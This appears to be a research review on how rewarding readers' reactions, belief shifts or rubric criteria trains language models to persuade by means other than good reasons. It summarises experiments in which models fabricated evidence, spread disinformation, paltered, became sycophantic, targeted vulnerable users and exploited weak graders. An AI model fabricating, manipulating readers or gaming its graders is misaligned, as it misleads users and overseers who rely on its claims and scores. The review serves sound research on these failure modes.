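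When the judge hears "guilty", she knows that half of the 60 defendants with that result are guilty, so she convicts. When she hears "innocent", she knows the defendant is innocent, so she acquits. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

The prosecutor chooses which evidence will exist, but he doesn't hide or lie about the results, so "selective disclosure", as this is sometimes called, is a loose description. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the real example of tobacco companies, which commission outside studies of smoking and can limit how precise those studies are.

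The judge gains nothing from this evidence. She decides 70 of 100 cases correctly (she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent people), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. A fully informative investigation would have let her decide all 100 correctly. So even when every statement is true and the reader is perfectly rational, scoring the reader's decision can reward evidence that doesn't improve the decision.

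### Why a yes-or-no mark matters

The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision jumps at a belief of 0.5. His payoff is 0 below that belief and 1 at or above it. To find his best result, Kamenica and Gentzkow draw the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the graph of his payoff. Here the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays flat. At the starting belief of 0.3, its height is 0.6, which is the conviction rate.

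The constraint on him is that the judge's average belief can't change. If $\mu_0$ is the starting belief and $\tau$ is the distribution of her beliefs after the investigation, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\tau}[\mu]=\mu_0$$

In the example, 40% of cases end at a belief of 0 and 60% end at 0.5. The average is $0.4\times 0+0.6\times 0.5=0.3$, which is the belief she started with. Economists call the requirement that the average equal the starting belief *Bayes plausibility*, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that it is the only limit rationality puts on how the prosecutor can change her beliefs.

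If the prosecutor's payoff rose in a straight line with the judge's belief, he would have nothing to gain, because his average payoff would depend only on the judge's average belief. A rubric criterion such as "the reader is reassured" is marked met or not met, so it probably has a threshold like the judge's. With a rational reader, well-chosen evidence can then raise how often the criterion is met without raising the reader's average confidence. A reward equal to the shift in that reader's belief would rise in a straight line, so it would average zero for any strategy, honest or not.

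### When average belief does move

A model trained on belief shift may still raise its readers' confidence across thousands of claims. That can't happen under the assumptions of the prosecutor example, so at least one of those assumptions must be false. Either the readers were already miscalibrated, or they didn't correctly allow for how the model chose its evidence.

A shift in readers' average belief is benign when it corrects miscalibration. Suppose readers start with 50% confidence in each of a set of claims, and 80% of the claims are true. A model that only showed them conclusive evidence for or against each claim would raise their average confidence from 50% to 80%. The 30-point shift measures a correction the readers needed.

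In the harmful case, the courtroom judge doesn't know how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and she takes "guilty" as proof of guilt. She is now certain of guilt in 60 of 100 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40, so her average belief in guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.6. This shift is also +30 on a scale of 100, so a reward equal to the shift is the same in both cases, even though this time she is certain that 30 innocent people are guilty.

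The comparison partly answers the objection about good reasons. Complete and accurate evidence can raise average confidence only to the share of claims that are true, which was 80 in the benign example. The remaining 20 points of reward can come only from making readers overconfident on average. If a developer had the model argue only for true claims, this gap in the average would close, but individual readers could still believe those claims for bad reasons.

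The same reasoning makes experiments harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues give their simulated jurors an initial belief in guilt of either 0.5 or 0.1. If the evidence supports guilt in a larger share of the cases than that, some upward movement would be appropriate, but we can't tell how much from the belief shift alone.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Kamenica and Gentzkow's result assumes that the receiver updates by Bayes's rule, shares the sender's prior, and knows how the sender chose the information. It also assumes that the sender can't distort or conceal the outcome afterwards. None of these assumptions fits a rubric-trained model and its readers very well, though the mismatches don't all shift the result in the same direction.

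Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, consider a politician who wants a bureaucrat to put more effort into a policy and can first run a public trial of it. In their example, no trial raises the politician's expected payoff if the two start with the same beliefs. But if the politician is more optimistic than the bureaucrat, she can expect an informative trial to bring him closer to her view, even if both interpret it correctly. Which of them is miscalibrated depends on how well the policy actually works.

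The prosecutor publicly commits to an investigation before he knows the result, and a language model makes no such commitment. But Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains at least as much with commitment as in any other communication game between the same two parties, so a rational judge convicts at most 60% of defendants. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds conditions under which a sender can reach that limit anyway. In its example, a sender may be able to run several experiments, so the receiver requires stronger evidence from any single favourable one. A rational reader who suspects that the writer picked the best of many results should likewise discount that result.

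*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) cites early evidence that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but by less than Bayes's rule requires. Revising too little doesn't by itself shift the average belief. If the judge moved only half as far as the rule requires, her beliefs would end at 0.15 and 0.4, and the average would still be 0.3. She would also never convict on that investigation, because 0.4 is below her threshold. The average would shift only if people reacted more strongly to favourable information than to unfavourable or missing information.

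There is experimental evidence that they do, at least when information is missing. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which senders could disclose or withhold what they knew. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown unless they got repeated feedback, which an owner who receives one recall letter doesn't get.

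People aren't defenceless, however. *Under the Influence* (2026) reviews research on *epistemic vigilance*, the capacity to monitor how reliable other people are and what they want. Some recent work it cites finds that a Bayesian model that takes the adviser's motives into account best describes how people use advice. Other work finds that speakers can exploit a blind spot people have for certain indirect inferences. So the laboratory result of Jin and colleagues probably doesn't mean that readers take everything at face value.

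The assumption that the receiver knows the sender's strategy seems to be the furthest from how training works. When the prosecutor changes his investigation, the judge knows and adjusts. A grader in reinforcement learning usually stays fixed while the policy changes. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory to language models and trains a sender while holding the receiver's parameters constant. A fixed receiver can discount persuasive writing in general, but it can't learn that this writer has started putting bad news in the sixth paragraph.

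Cheng and You checked whether their simulated receiver was plausible by having 45 people review 149 transcripts, and their analysis found that its beliefs moved in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. But this only checks individual updates, and each one could look reasonable while small errors in the same direction added up to an average shift. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) instead instructs some of its simulated receivers to include motivated reasoning when they update, so that they aren't purely Bayesian.

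### Rational persuasion and manipulation

The argument so far has relied on a contrast between good reasons and other means of influence. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, give this contrast a more exact form. They define *rationally persuasive* outputs by two conditions:

1. The output is likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviours, beliefs or preferences.
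2. It does so by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

*Manipulative* outputs also meet the condition about convincing users, but they do so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to impair the user's decision-making. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything, which makes both convenient for judging what training produces.

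An effect criterion tests only the condition that the two definitions share. A text gets the same mark whether it convinced its reader with facts or by exploiting a bias. To tell rational persuasion from manipulation, a grader has to look at how the text persuades, which mostly involves examining the text and the facts.

A developer could keep "the reader is convinced" and add a criterion against manipulation, but that criterion may be hard to apply because many texts mix legitimate persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits while also shaming a client about his body. Manipulation also doesn't require a falsehood. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation in which the listener ends up with a false belief, and note that someone can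 play on another person's emotions without creating one.

The letter that buries the plug's fault is hard to judge. Every factual statement about the plug is correct, so a grader checking for false claims about the fault would pass the letter. But its order and emphasis take advantage of the fact that many people stop reading early, which arguably meets the definition of manipulation. Every letter has to put something first, though, so a grader would need a view about which order serves the owner.

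The prosecutor is an even harder case because his persuasion seems rational. He reports relevant evidence honestly and exploits no bias, and the judge knows exactly what he is doing, yet she decides no better than if she had heard nothing. El-Sayed and colleagues allow for something like this when they separate harm in the *process* of persuasion from harm in its *outcome*. They say rational persuasion usually involves no harm in the process but can still end badly when someone lacks important information, as when a person is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Ruling out manipulation would therefore address only part of the problem of choosing evidence for its effect.

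### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to locate the incentive without deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, which mark the agent's decision and its reward and draw arrows from causes to effects. In one example, a recommendation system chooses posts to show a user and earns its reward from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions.

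Everitt and colleagues say that the system has an *instrumental control incentive* on the user's opinion if changing that opinion is a way of getting more reward. In symbols, write $U$ for the reward, $X$ for the opinion and $X_d$ for the opinion that would result from some decision $d$. There is an incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid o]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid o]$$

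where $o$ is what the system observes before it decides. The left side is the reward the system could expect if it acted as usual but the user held the opinion that $d$ would have produced. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward.

With an effect criterion scored on the grader's own reaction, the only path runs from the letter to the grader's reaction to the score. With a content criterion, one path runs through whether the letter includes the fault rate, and another runs through the grader's impression of the letter, because an impressed grader may give a mark that the letter doesn't deserve. The diagram therefore allows for an incentive to influence the grader in both cases. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of incentives, but the two equations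 show that accurate grading closes the path through the grader's impression for a content criterion and not for an effect on the grader.

When the grader predicts an owner's reaction, the policy surprisingly has no instrumental control incentive on any real owner's beliefs. No owner reads the letters during training, so no real owner's beliefs lie on a path to the score in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for the recommendation system, which is to reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Altering the real user's opinions would then not increase its reward.

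But they add that the model has to predict whether the *original* user would click, ignoring any changes that earlier posts made to the user's opinions. A grader that predicts reassurance does the opposite, because it predicts a change in the owner's mind. The policy learns to write whatever would produce that change, and owners receive the resulting letters once the company starts sending them.

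Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalize this type of remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world *delicate* if a suitable reward for it is hard to write and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. They suggest a person's political beliefs as an example. They propose training the agent only on effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate the reward, the developer replaces the delicate part's actual state with the state it would have had under some default action.

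Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. They instead calculate the reward as if the person were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

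In their simulation of a recommendation system, the method only slowed the drift in users' preferences, while accuracy stayed about the same. Even random recommendations changed preferences, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing an incentive to influence someone makes the outcome safe only if unintended side effects are unlikely to be harmful, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability* and admit is hard to prove.

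Applied to the heater rubric, the method would treat the owner's beliefs as delicate and hold them where they would have been without the letter. Every letter would then get the same marks for reassurance and satisfaction, so only the 4 content points could separate them. The soothing letter would get none of those points, and the frank and burying letters would both get all 4. The policy would no longer gain by burying the fault rate, but it would have no incentive to put it first either.

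## What models learn when trained on readers' reactions

Since at least 2024, researchers have run experiments that test whether training teaches models to influence readers by means other than good reasons. They have optimized models to shift a juror's belief, win a shopper's choice or please a user, and then looked at what else changed in the text. None of the rewards was a single rubric item, so applying the results to an item such as "the reader is reassured" requires a further inference.

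### A prosecutor rewarded for the juror's belief

Wei and colleagues, whose belief-shift reward came up earlier, ran the most detailed of these experiments. They used 1,221 criminal cases heard at the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence that the prosecutor has to argue from. This makes fabrications easier to identify than in most persuasion tasks. A claim counts as a fabrication if it asserts a specific new fact, such as a named witness or a document, that isn't in the evidence or the case background.

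Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor, and a larger one, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror. The prosecutor made three arguments of about 500 words, and after each one the juror gave a probability of guilt. The juror was either neutral, starting at a probability of 0.5, or "stubborn", starting at 0.1 with instructions to discount vague arguments and demand specific, corroborated proof. Wei and colleagues trained each prosecutor for 100 steps on 1,121 cases and kept another 100 cases for testing.

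The prompt instructed the prosecutor to make conviction as likely as possible, but it also included the line "Be honest about what you present," and nothing in the set-up asked for dishonesty.

With the stubborn juror, the average belief shift on the test cases rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The juror started with a belief of 0.1, so the trained prosecutors left it about 96% sure of guilt on average. That confidence would be right only if about 96% of the defendants were guilty. Fabricated claims also rose, from about one per game to more than six.

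One test case concerned the theft of a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained 4B prosecutor cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and video did not exist in the period covered. The prosecutor said only one of the defendants could get into the room where the bag was found, although a constable had testified that the key was on the outside of the door. It also told the juror that the evidence now raised the probability of guilt above 90%.

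Wei and colleagues counted such tactics using a catalogue of 42 persuasion strategies, 31 of which they call aligned and 11 misaligned. The misaligned ones either distort the facts, as fabrication does, or coerce the juror, for example by dictating what probability to report. The average number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. The catalogue is fairly lenient, since it classes anchoring, time pressure and appeals to guilt or fear as aligned. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition would class some of these as manipulation, so the count probably leaves out some influence that doesn't work through reasons.

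The prosecutor fabricated more often when it was trained against a more demanding reader. After training against the neutral juror, the 4B model fabricated something in 73% of games. After training against the stubborn juror, it did so in nearly all of them. A likely explanation is that the stubborn juror asked for specific proof but the list of real evidence was fixed, so once the prosecutor ran out of real specifics, it could only supply more by making them up.

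The juror also couldn't see the evidence list, and it was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that whatever the prosecutor revealed "is always true". This probably made fabrication much more effective than it would be with a juror who could see the list. The result therefore applies most directly to readers who want details and can't check them. An owner reading a recall letter and a grader without reference facts are both in roughly that position.

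### Honest tactics earned reward too

The reward didn't favour dishonest tactics over all others. Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 games under different prompts, some of which told the prosecutor to use one named strategy and no other. They then asked which strategies went with a higher final belief. A raw comparison would mislead, because some cases have stronger evidence and some prompts produce better arguments. So they subtracted the average effect of each case and of each combination of model and prompt, and correlated what was left:

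$$r_k=\text{Corr}(\tilde{x}_k,\tilde{y})$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is the juror's final belief minus the value predicted from the case and the set-up, and $\tilde{x}_k$ is the same difference for the use of strategy $k$.

Misrepresentation, belief coercion and fabrication were among the strategies with the highest correlations, and training increased these three the most. Anchoring and the logical appeals mentioned earlier also had positive correlations. Wei and colleagues conclude that training could lead models to whichever effective strategies are easiest to find, whether or not those strategies are aligned.

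The correlations can't show that fabrication caused the larger shifts, because arguments with fabricated evidence may also have been more assertive or more detailed in other ways. Belief coercion seems the result least likely to carry over to people. The juror had to output a number. When a prosecutor announces that the probability of guilt is now above 90%, a language model may copy that number, but a person would resent the announcement.

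### Fabrication without knowing it

To find out whether fabricated claims were lies or mistakes, Wei and colleagues took 100 of them from each of three stages of training (the start, step 50 and step 100) and asked the models whether each claim was true. One version of the question gave only the case and the evidence. The other replayed the trial up to the moment before the claim, when the judge interrupted the prosecutor and required a truthful answer.

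Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognize, which suggests that they had become more blatant. But on the same claims, models from later in training were worse at recognizing fabrications. Models also made more errors when they answered as the prosecutor. Since the models accepted some of their own fabrications as true, at least part of the increase probably wasn't knowing deception. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that has spent 100 steps arguing for guilt may call a claim that helps its case "true" out of habit. Recognizing fabrications wasn't enough to prevent them, since models that later learned to recognize them almost perfectly used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

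Without further training, the same models also played a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, in 211 games, and a nutritionist advising a patient about energy levels, in 28 games. Both models fabricated substantially more than before their training as prosecutors, and the 8B model's number of fabricated claims more than doubled. The nutrition games all use the same five facts. Both tasks also still involve persuading a simulated listener, so they don't show whether a model trained this way would fabricate when someone simply asks it a question.

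All of these counts depend on the judgments of a language model, the same one that played the juror. Doctoral students reviewed its verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. But those games came from models before training or from models trained with an added penalty for misaligned strategies. None came from the runs that rewarded belief shift alone, where the count reached six per game. The judge's errors would have to increase greatly during training to explain a rise from one to six, so the count does seem to have risen, though the exact numbers are less certain. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, showed a similar pattern.

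### Shoppers, voters and social media users

In the prosecutor experiment the juror reported its own belief. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a simulated audience whose members had to choose between two messages. A model wrote two sales pitches for a product, two campaign statements for a candidate or two social media posts about a news story. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, each of whom picked a pitch to buy from, a candidate to vote for or a post to like. (The example characters include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, so these are not quite ordinary consumers.)

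The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the message that most of the audience preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained the models to predict what each character had thought about the two messages. In all three tasks, they instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked messages written for 1,024 new products, candidates or stories.

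The abstract describes the results as relative increases, including a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. The absolute rates give a better sense of scale. This table shows the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged before training and after training with text feedback:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
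| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

The 188.6% rise is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. It is one of the most stable results, because GPT-4o checked the same posts three times and got nearly the same rates each time. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

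Other results are much weaker. El and Zou report a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing for Llama, from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. The whole rise comes from one of three checks, and the rates in the other two were the same before and after training. When Qwen was fine-tuned only on winning pitches, its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, even though the audience barely preferred the new pitches to the old ones (50.08% to 49.92%). If the audience wasn't rewarding misrepresentation, the increase may have been a side effect of the fine-tuning itself. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help separate the two explanations.

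Llama's disinformation rate on social media fell instead, from 7.78% to 5.53%, while its posts became somewhat more popular. So a model can get more likes without inventing more. But the disinformation check flags any number or statistic that isn't in the source, so a model that used fewer numbers would also score better, and a post that misled readers without using numbers would pass.

What a model learns from readers' reactions also seems to depend quite a lot on who the readers are. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%.

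In one check with real people, El and Zou showed 38 respondents pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The respondents chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. That is close to the simulated shoppers' 55.9%, which is decent evidence that the simulation predicted people's preferences in this task. El and Zou's significance test somewhat overstates the certainty, because it treats the 925 choices as independent although each respondent made about 24 of them. The respondents were asked only about buying, so the result doesn't show whether they would have noticed or minded a false claim.

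### Claims about what the assistant doesn't know

A reader who can't check a claim may also be disappointed to hear "I don't know". Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested how rewarding immediate user satisfaction in training affects such admissions. In their simulated marketplace, a user who can see only the prices asks an assistant for a product with a certain feature. The assistant may know that the cheapest product has the feature, know that it doesn't, or have no information either way.

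They compared Llama-3-8B before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback aimed at user satisfaction. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the assistant said that the cheapest product had the feature:

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| No information | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

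When the assistant had no information, it said so 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% of the time afterwards. In the marketplace, more than 80% of the trained assistant's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. A developer who saw only the ratings would have counted this as a success, even though the assistant's claims had become much less reliable.

The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. Liang and colleagues measure this indifference with an index:

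$$\text{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to a statement when answering a multiple-choice question about it, $y$ is 1 if the model tells the user the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false, and $r$ is the correlation between $p$ and $y$. A model that always says what it believes scores near 0 on the index, and so does one that always says the opposite, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. A score near 1 means the model's claims depend little on its beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285.

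Liang and colleagues take this to mean that the model had mainly stopped reporting the truth, rather than become confused about it. In the prosecutor experiment, by contrast, models became worse at recognizing their own fabrications. The two results are compatible, because the first concerns a product feature and the second concerns claims that the model has just invented. But they suggest that no single account of what the model "knows" covers all of these cases.

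Training also increased *paltering*, which means using literally true statements to mislead. In the marketplace it became 57.8% more frequent. Liang and colleagues also related each kind of misleading language to how well users' purchases turned out. The estimated harm from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their utility scale, while the harm from unverified claims stayed about the same. The burying letter about the heater could arguably count as paltering.

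The paltering figures are less certain than those in the table, because misleading language is much harder to judge than whether an assistant said that a phone supports 5G. People who labelled the same texts for misleading language barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The language model that did the labelling matched the majority of human labels in 70% to 90% of cases. The increases were also smaller outside the marketplace, with each form of misleading language rising by about 8% to 10% on a set of 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant.

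Readers' reactions would favour the trained assistant partly because people tend to go along with firm answers. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) gave annotators pairs of deceptive answers. In 78% of comparisons, the annotators said they'd be more likely to follow the answer the model had reported being more willing to defend. This is evidence about readers, not about training on their reactions, but if firmness attracts agreement whether or not a claim is true, rewarding agreement will reinforce firmness.

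### Persuading real people

Experiments with simulated readers don't measure how real people react. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to filling this gap. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models that tried to change their mind on a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after.

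The researchers used over 56,000 conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change a person's opinion. In later conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is selection rather than reinforcement learning, because the model that writes the replies doesn't change, but both methods favor text that is predicted to move the reader.

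Selection increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.32 percentage points on average. For the small Llama-3.1-8B, the effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. Selection added only 0.63 points for commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, so choosing among them makes less difference. Fine-tuning models on 9,000 successful conversations had no significant effect.

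The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. No one had told the models to be inaccurate, and the reward model predicted only changes of opinion.

The model was most persuasive when it gave people what looked like evidence. With the best of eight prompts, an instruction to provide facts and information, it moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Prompts based on moral reframing or deep canvassing (a method used by door-to-door campaigners) did worse than the basic one. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about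 0.3 points more persuasion.

This partly supports the view that good reasons persuade. People responded more to facts, or what they took for facts, than to appeals designed around their psychology. But someone who hears 25 claims in nine minutes has little chance of checking them, so a false claim can presumably persuade almost as well as a true one. Rewarding persuasion then encourages making many claims and does not penalize errors.

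### User ratings in a commercial product

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on simulated thumbs-up-style feedback and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. This makes the problem hard to find with spot checks. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

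A milder case occurred in ChatGPT about half a year later. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind the product, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

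The GPT-4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

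OpenAI's update is weaker evidence about cause than the controlled experiments. It also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. But it is the only case here that involves a widely used product, and the only one in which the reader's reaction was one of several signals, as it would be in a rubric.

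It also shows how an evaluation can miss the same problem as the reward. If a model has learned to please people, asking a new group whether they're pleased won't reveal the problem. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' response.

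### Screening rubrics by their wording

Someone can train a model to mislead people without writing "deceive the customer" in the rubric. A company that wants to play down a dangerous fault in its heater can write "the reader is reassured that the heater is safe to use", and an honest company with a safe heater could write the same thing. A business that trains models on its customers' rubrics could search both rubrics for harmful words and would find none.

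The experiments support part of this worry. Wei and colleagues rewarded a change in belief, and El and Zou rewarded an audience's choice. Neither reward was defined in terms of deceit, and the prompts included requests for honesty. Fabrication still rose in the first experiment, as did some kinds of misleading content in the second, so harmless wording in the reward did not guarantee harmless training.

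When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task because of its subject. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract engagement on social media, although Qwen had its largest relative increase in disinformation on the social media task. Screening by subject can be reasonable, since election disinformation is a serious harm, but it doesn't identify which rewards encourage a model to make things up.

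A word search would probably fail on rubrics too, but this is an inference, since none of these researchers tested a screening method. A single criterion also differs from their rewards in ways that could weaken the effect. "The reader is reassured" may be worth only a few points among many, and an accuracy criterion with a well-informed grader could outweigh it. It is also either met or not met, so a letter that has reassured its reader can gain nothing more from it, whereas the prosecutor earned more for every further increase in belief. The results therefore don't imply that every rubric with such a criterion will produce a dishonest model.

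A rule that flagged every criterion about the reader would catch the heater company, but also many other people. Four of the twelve published criteria classified earlier are about effects on readers, and all four come from medical rubrics written with no apparent ill intent. The rule would also cast suspicion on a tutor who scores whether a student understood the lesson.

In the experiments with prosecutors, sales pitches and product features, researchers found the dishonesty by comparing the model's text with a list of evidence, a product description or a table of features. Someone screening the heater company's rubric has no such record of the facts. One criterion requires the letter to give the fault rate correctly but doesn't include the rate, 1 in 400, which is in the company's files.

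## How content criteria can still reward persuading the grader

Without the heater company's files, a grader can only judge whether the fault rate in a letter looks correct. A letter that says "our engineers have confirmed that fewer than 1 plug in 10,000 is affected" may well look more correct than one that admits to 1 in 400.

A content criterion gives reward when the grader judges that the text has the required property. Part of the reward can therefore come from misleading the grader, even if no criterion mentions a reader. This part is the grader's error in the earlier equation.

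### How much new credit is undeserved

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a policy earns credit through the grader's mistakes. They trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B, two on medical questions and two on scientific ones. The copies in each pair differed only in their grader, which was either weak (GPT-4o-mini) or strong (GPT-OSS-120B). Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a check and had no influence on training. The weak grader agreed with the majority of these three on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, while the strong grader agreed on about 92% of both.

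Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the policy's answers to 300 test questions and picked out the criteria that the training grader now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. These newly credited criteria are what the policy has apparently just learned to meet. If all three stronger models rejected one of them, the credit counted as incorrect. In symbols, let $N_k$ be 1 if criterion $k$ is newly credited and $J_k$ be 1 if all three stronger models reject it. The rate of incorrect new credit is then

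$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the criterion's weight and the sums run over all the test questions.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak grader wrongly accepted 10.3% of all criteria, so these percentages don't mean that it was wrong about most of them. A verdict that has just changed is more likely than most to be a mistake, because a careless grader sometimes gives a different verdict when only the wording has changed.

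The weak grader's total score rose sharply while the stronger models' score levelled off, which suggests that the policy was moving towards answers that the weak grader overrated. Random changes in the weak grader's verdicts could also raise the rate without any exploitation, because mistakes would make up a growing share of new credit once the policy stopped making real improvements. But random changes go in both directions, so they wouldn't raise the total score.

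Results on HealthBench, which has its own physician-written criteria, support this reading. The medical policy trained with the weak grader reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended. Larger policies did no better with the weak grader. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate of incorrect new credit also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

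Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their reference is a panel of models that may share the graders' blind spots. They did compare the panel with medical and scientific experts, and its members agreed with the experts about as well as human graders agree with one another on similar benchmarks. Requiring all three models to reject a credit before it counts as incorrect also keeps the count low.

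### Mostly careless matching

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 incorrect credits and had GPT-5.4 explain in one sentence how each mistake happened. The explanations fell into three groups, which this table illustrates with invented examples based on the heater letter.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The letter tells owners to unplug the heater but not how to replace it, and gets full credit for both |
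| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The letter offers a new plug, and the grader infers that it told owners to stop using the old one |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The letter says that "a small number" of plugs overheat, and the grader accepts this as the fault rate |

The grader made these mistakes even though it was instructed to accept a criterion only if every part was met. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many. During training, the policy's answers triggered these mistakes more often, but the proportions barely changed, so the policy doesn't seem to have found new ways to fool the grader.

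Most of this is careless reading rather than persuasion. A policy mentions a topic and gets credit for a precise claim because the grader didn't look closely. But the classification can't rule out persuasion, because GPT-5.4 was told to give a *structural* reason for each failure. If a confident tone led the grader to skip a check, the mistake would still appear as loose matching.

### Answers that vouch for themselves

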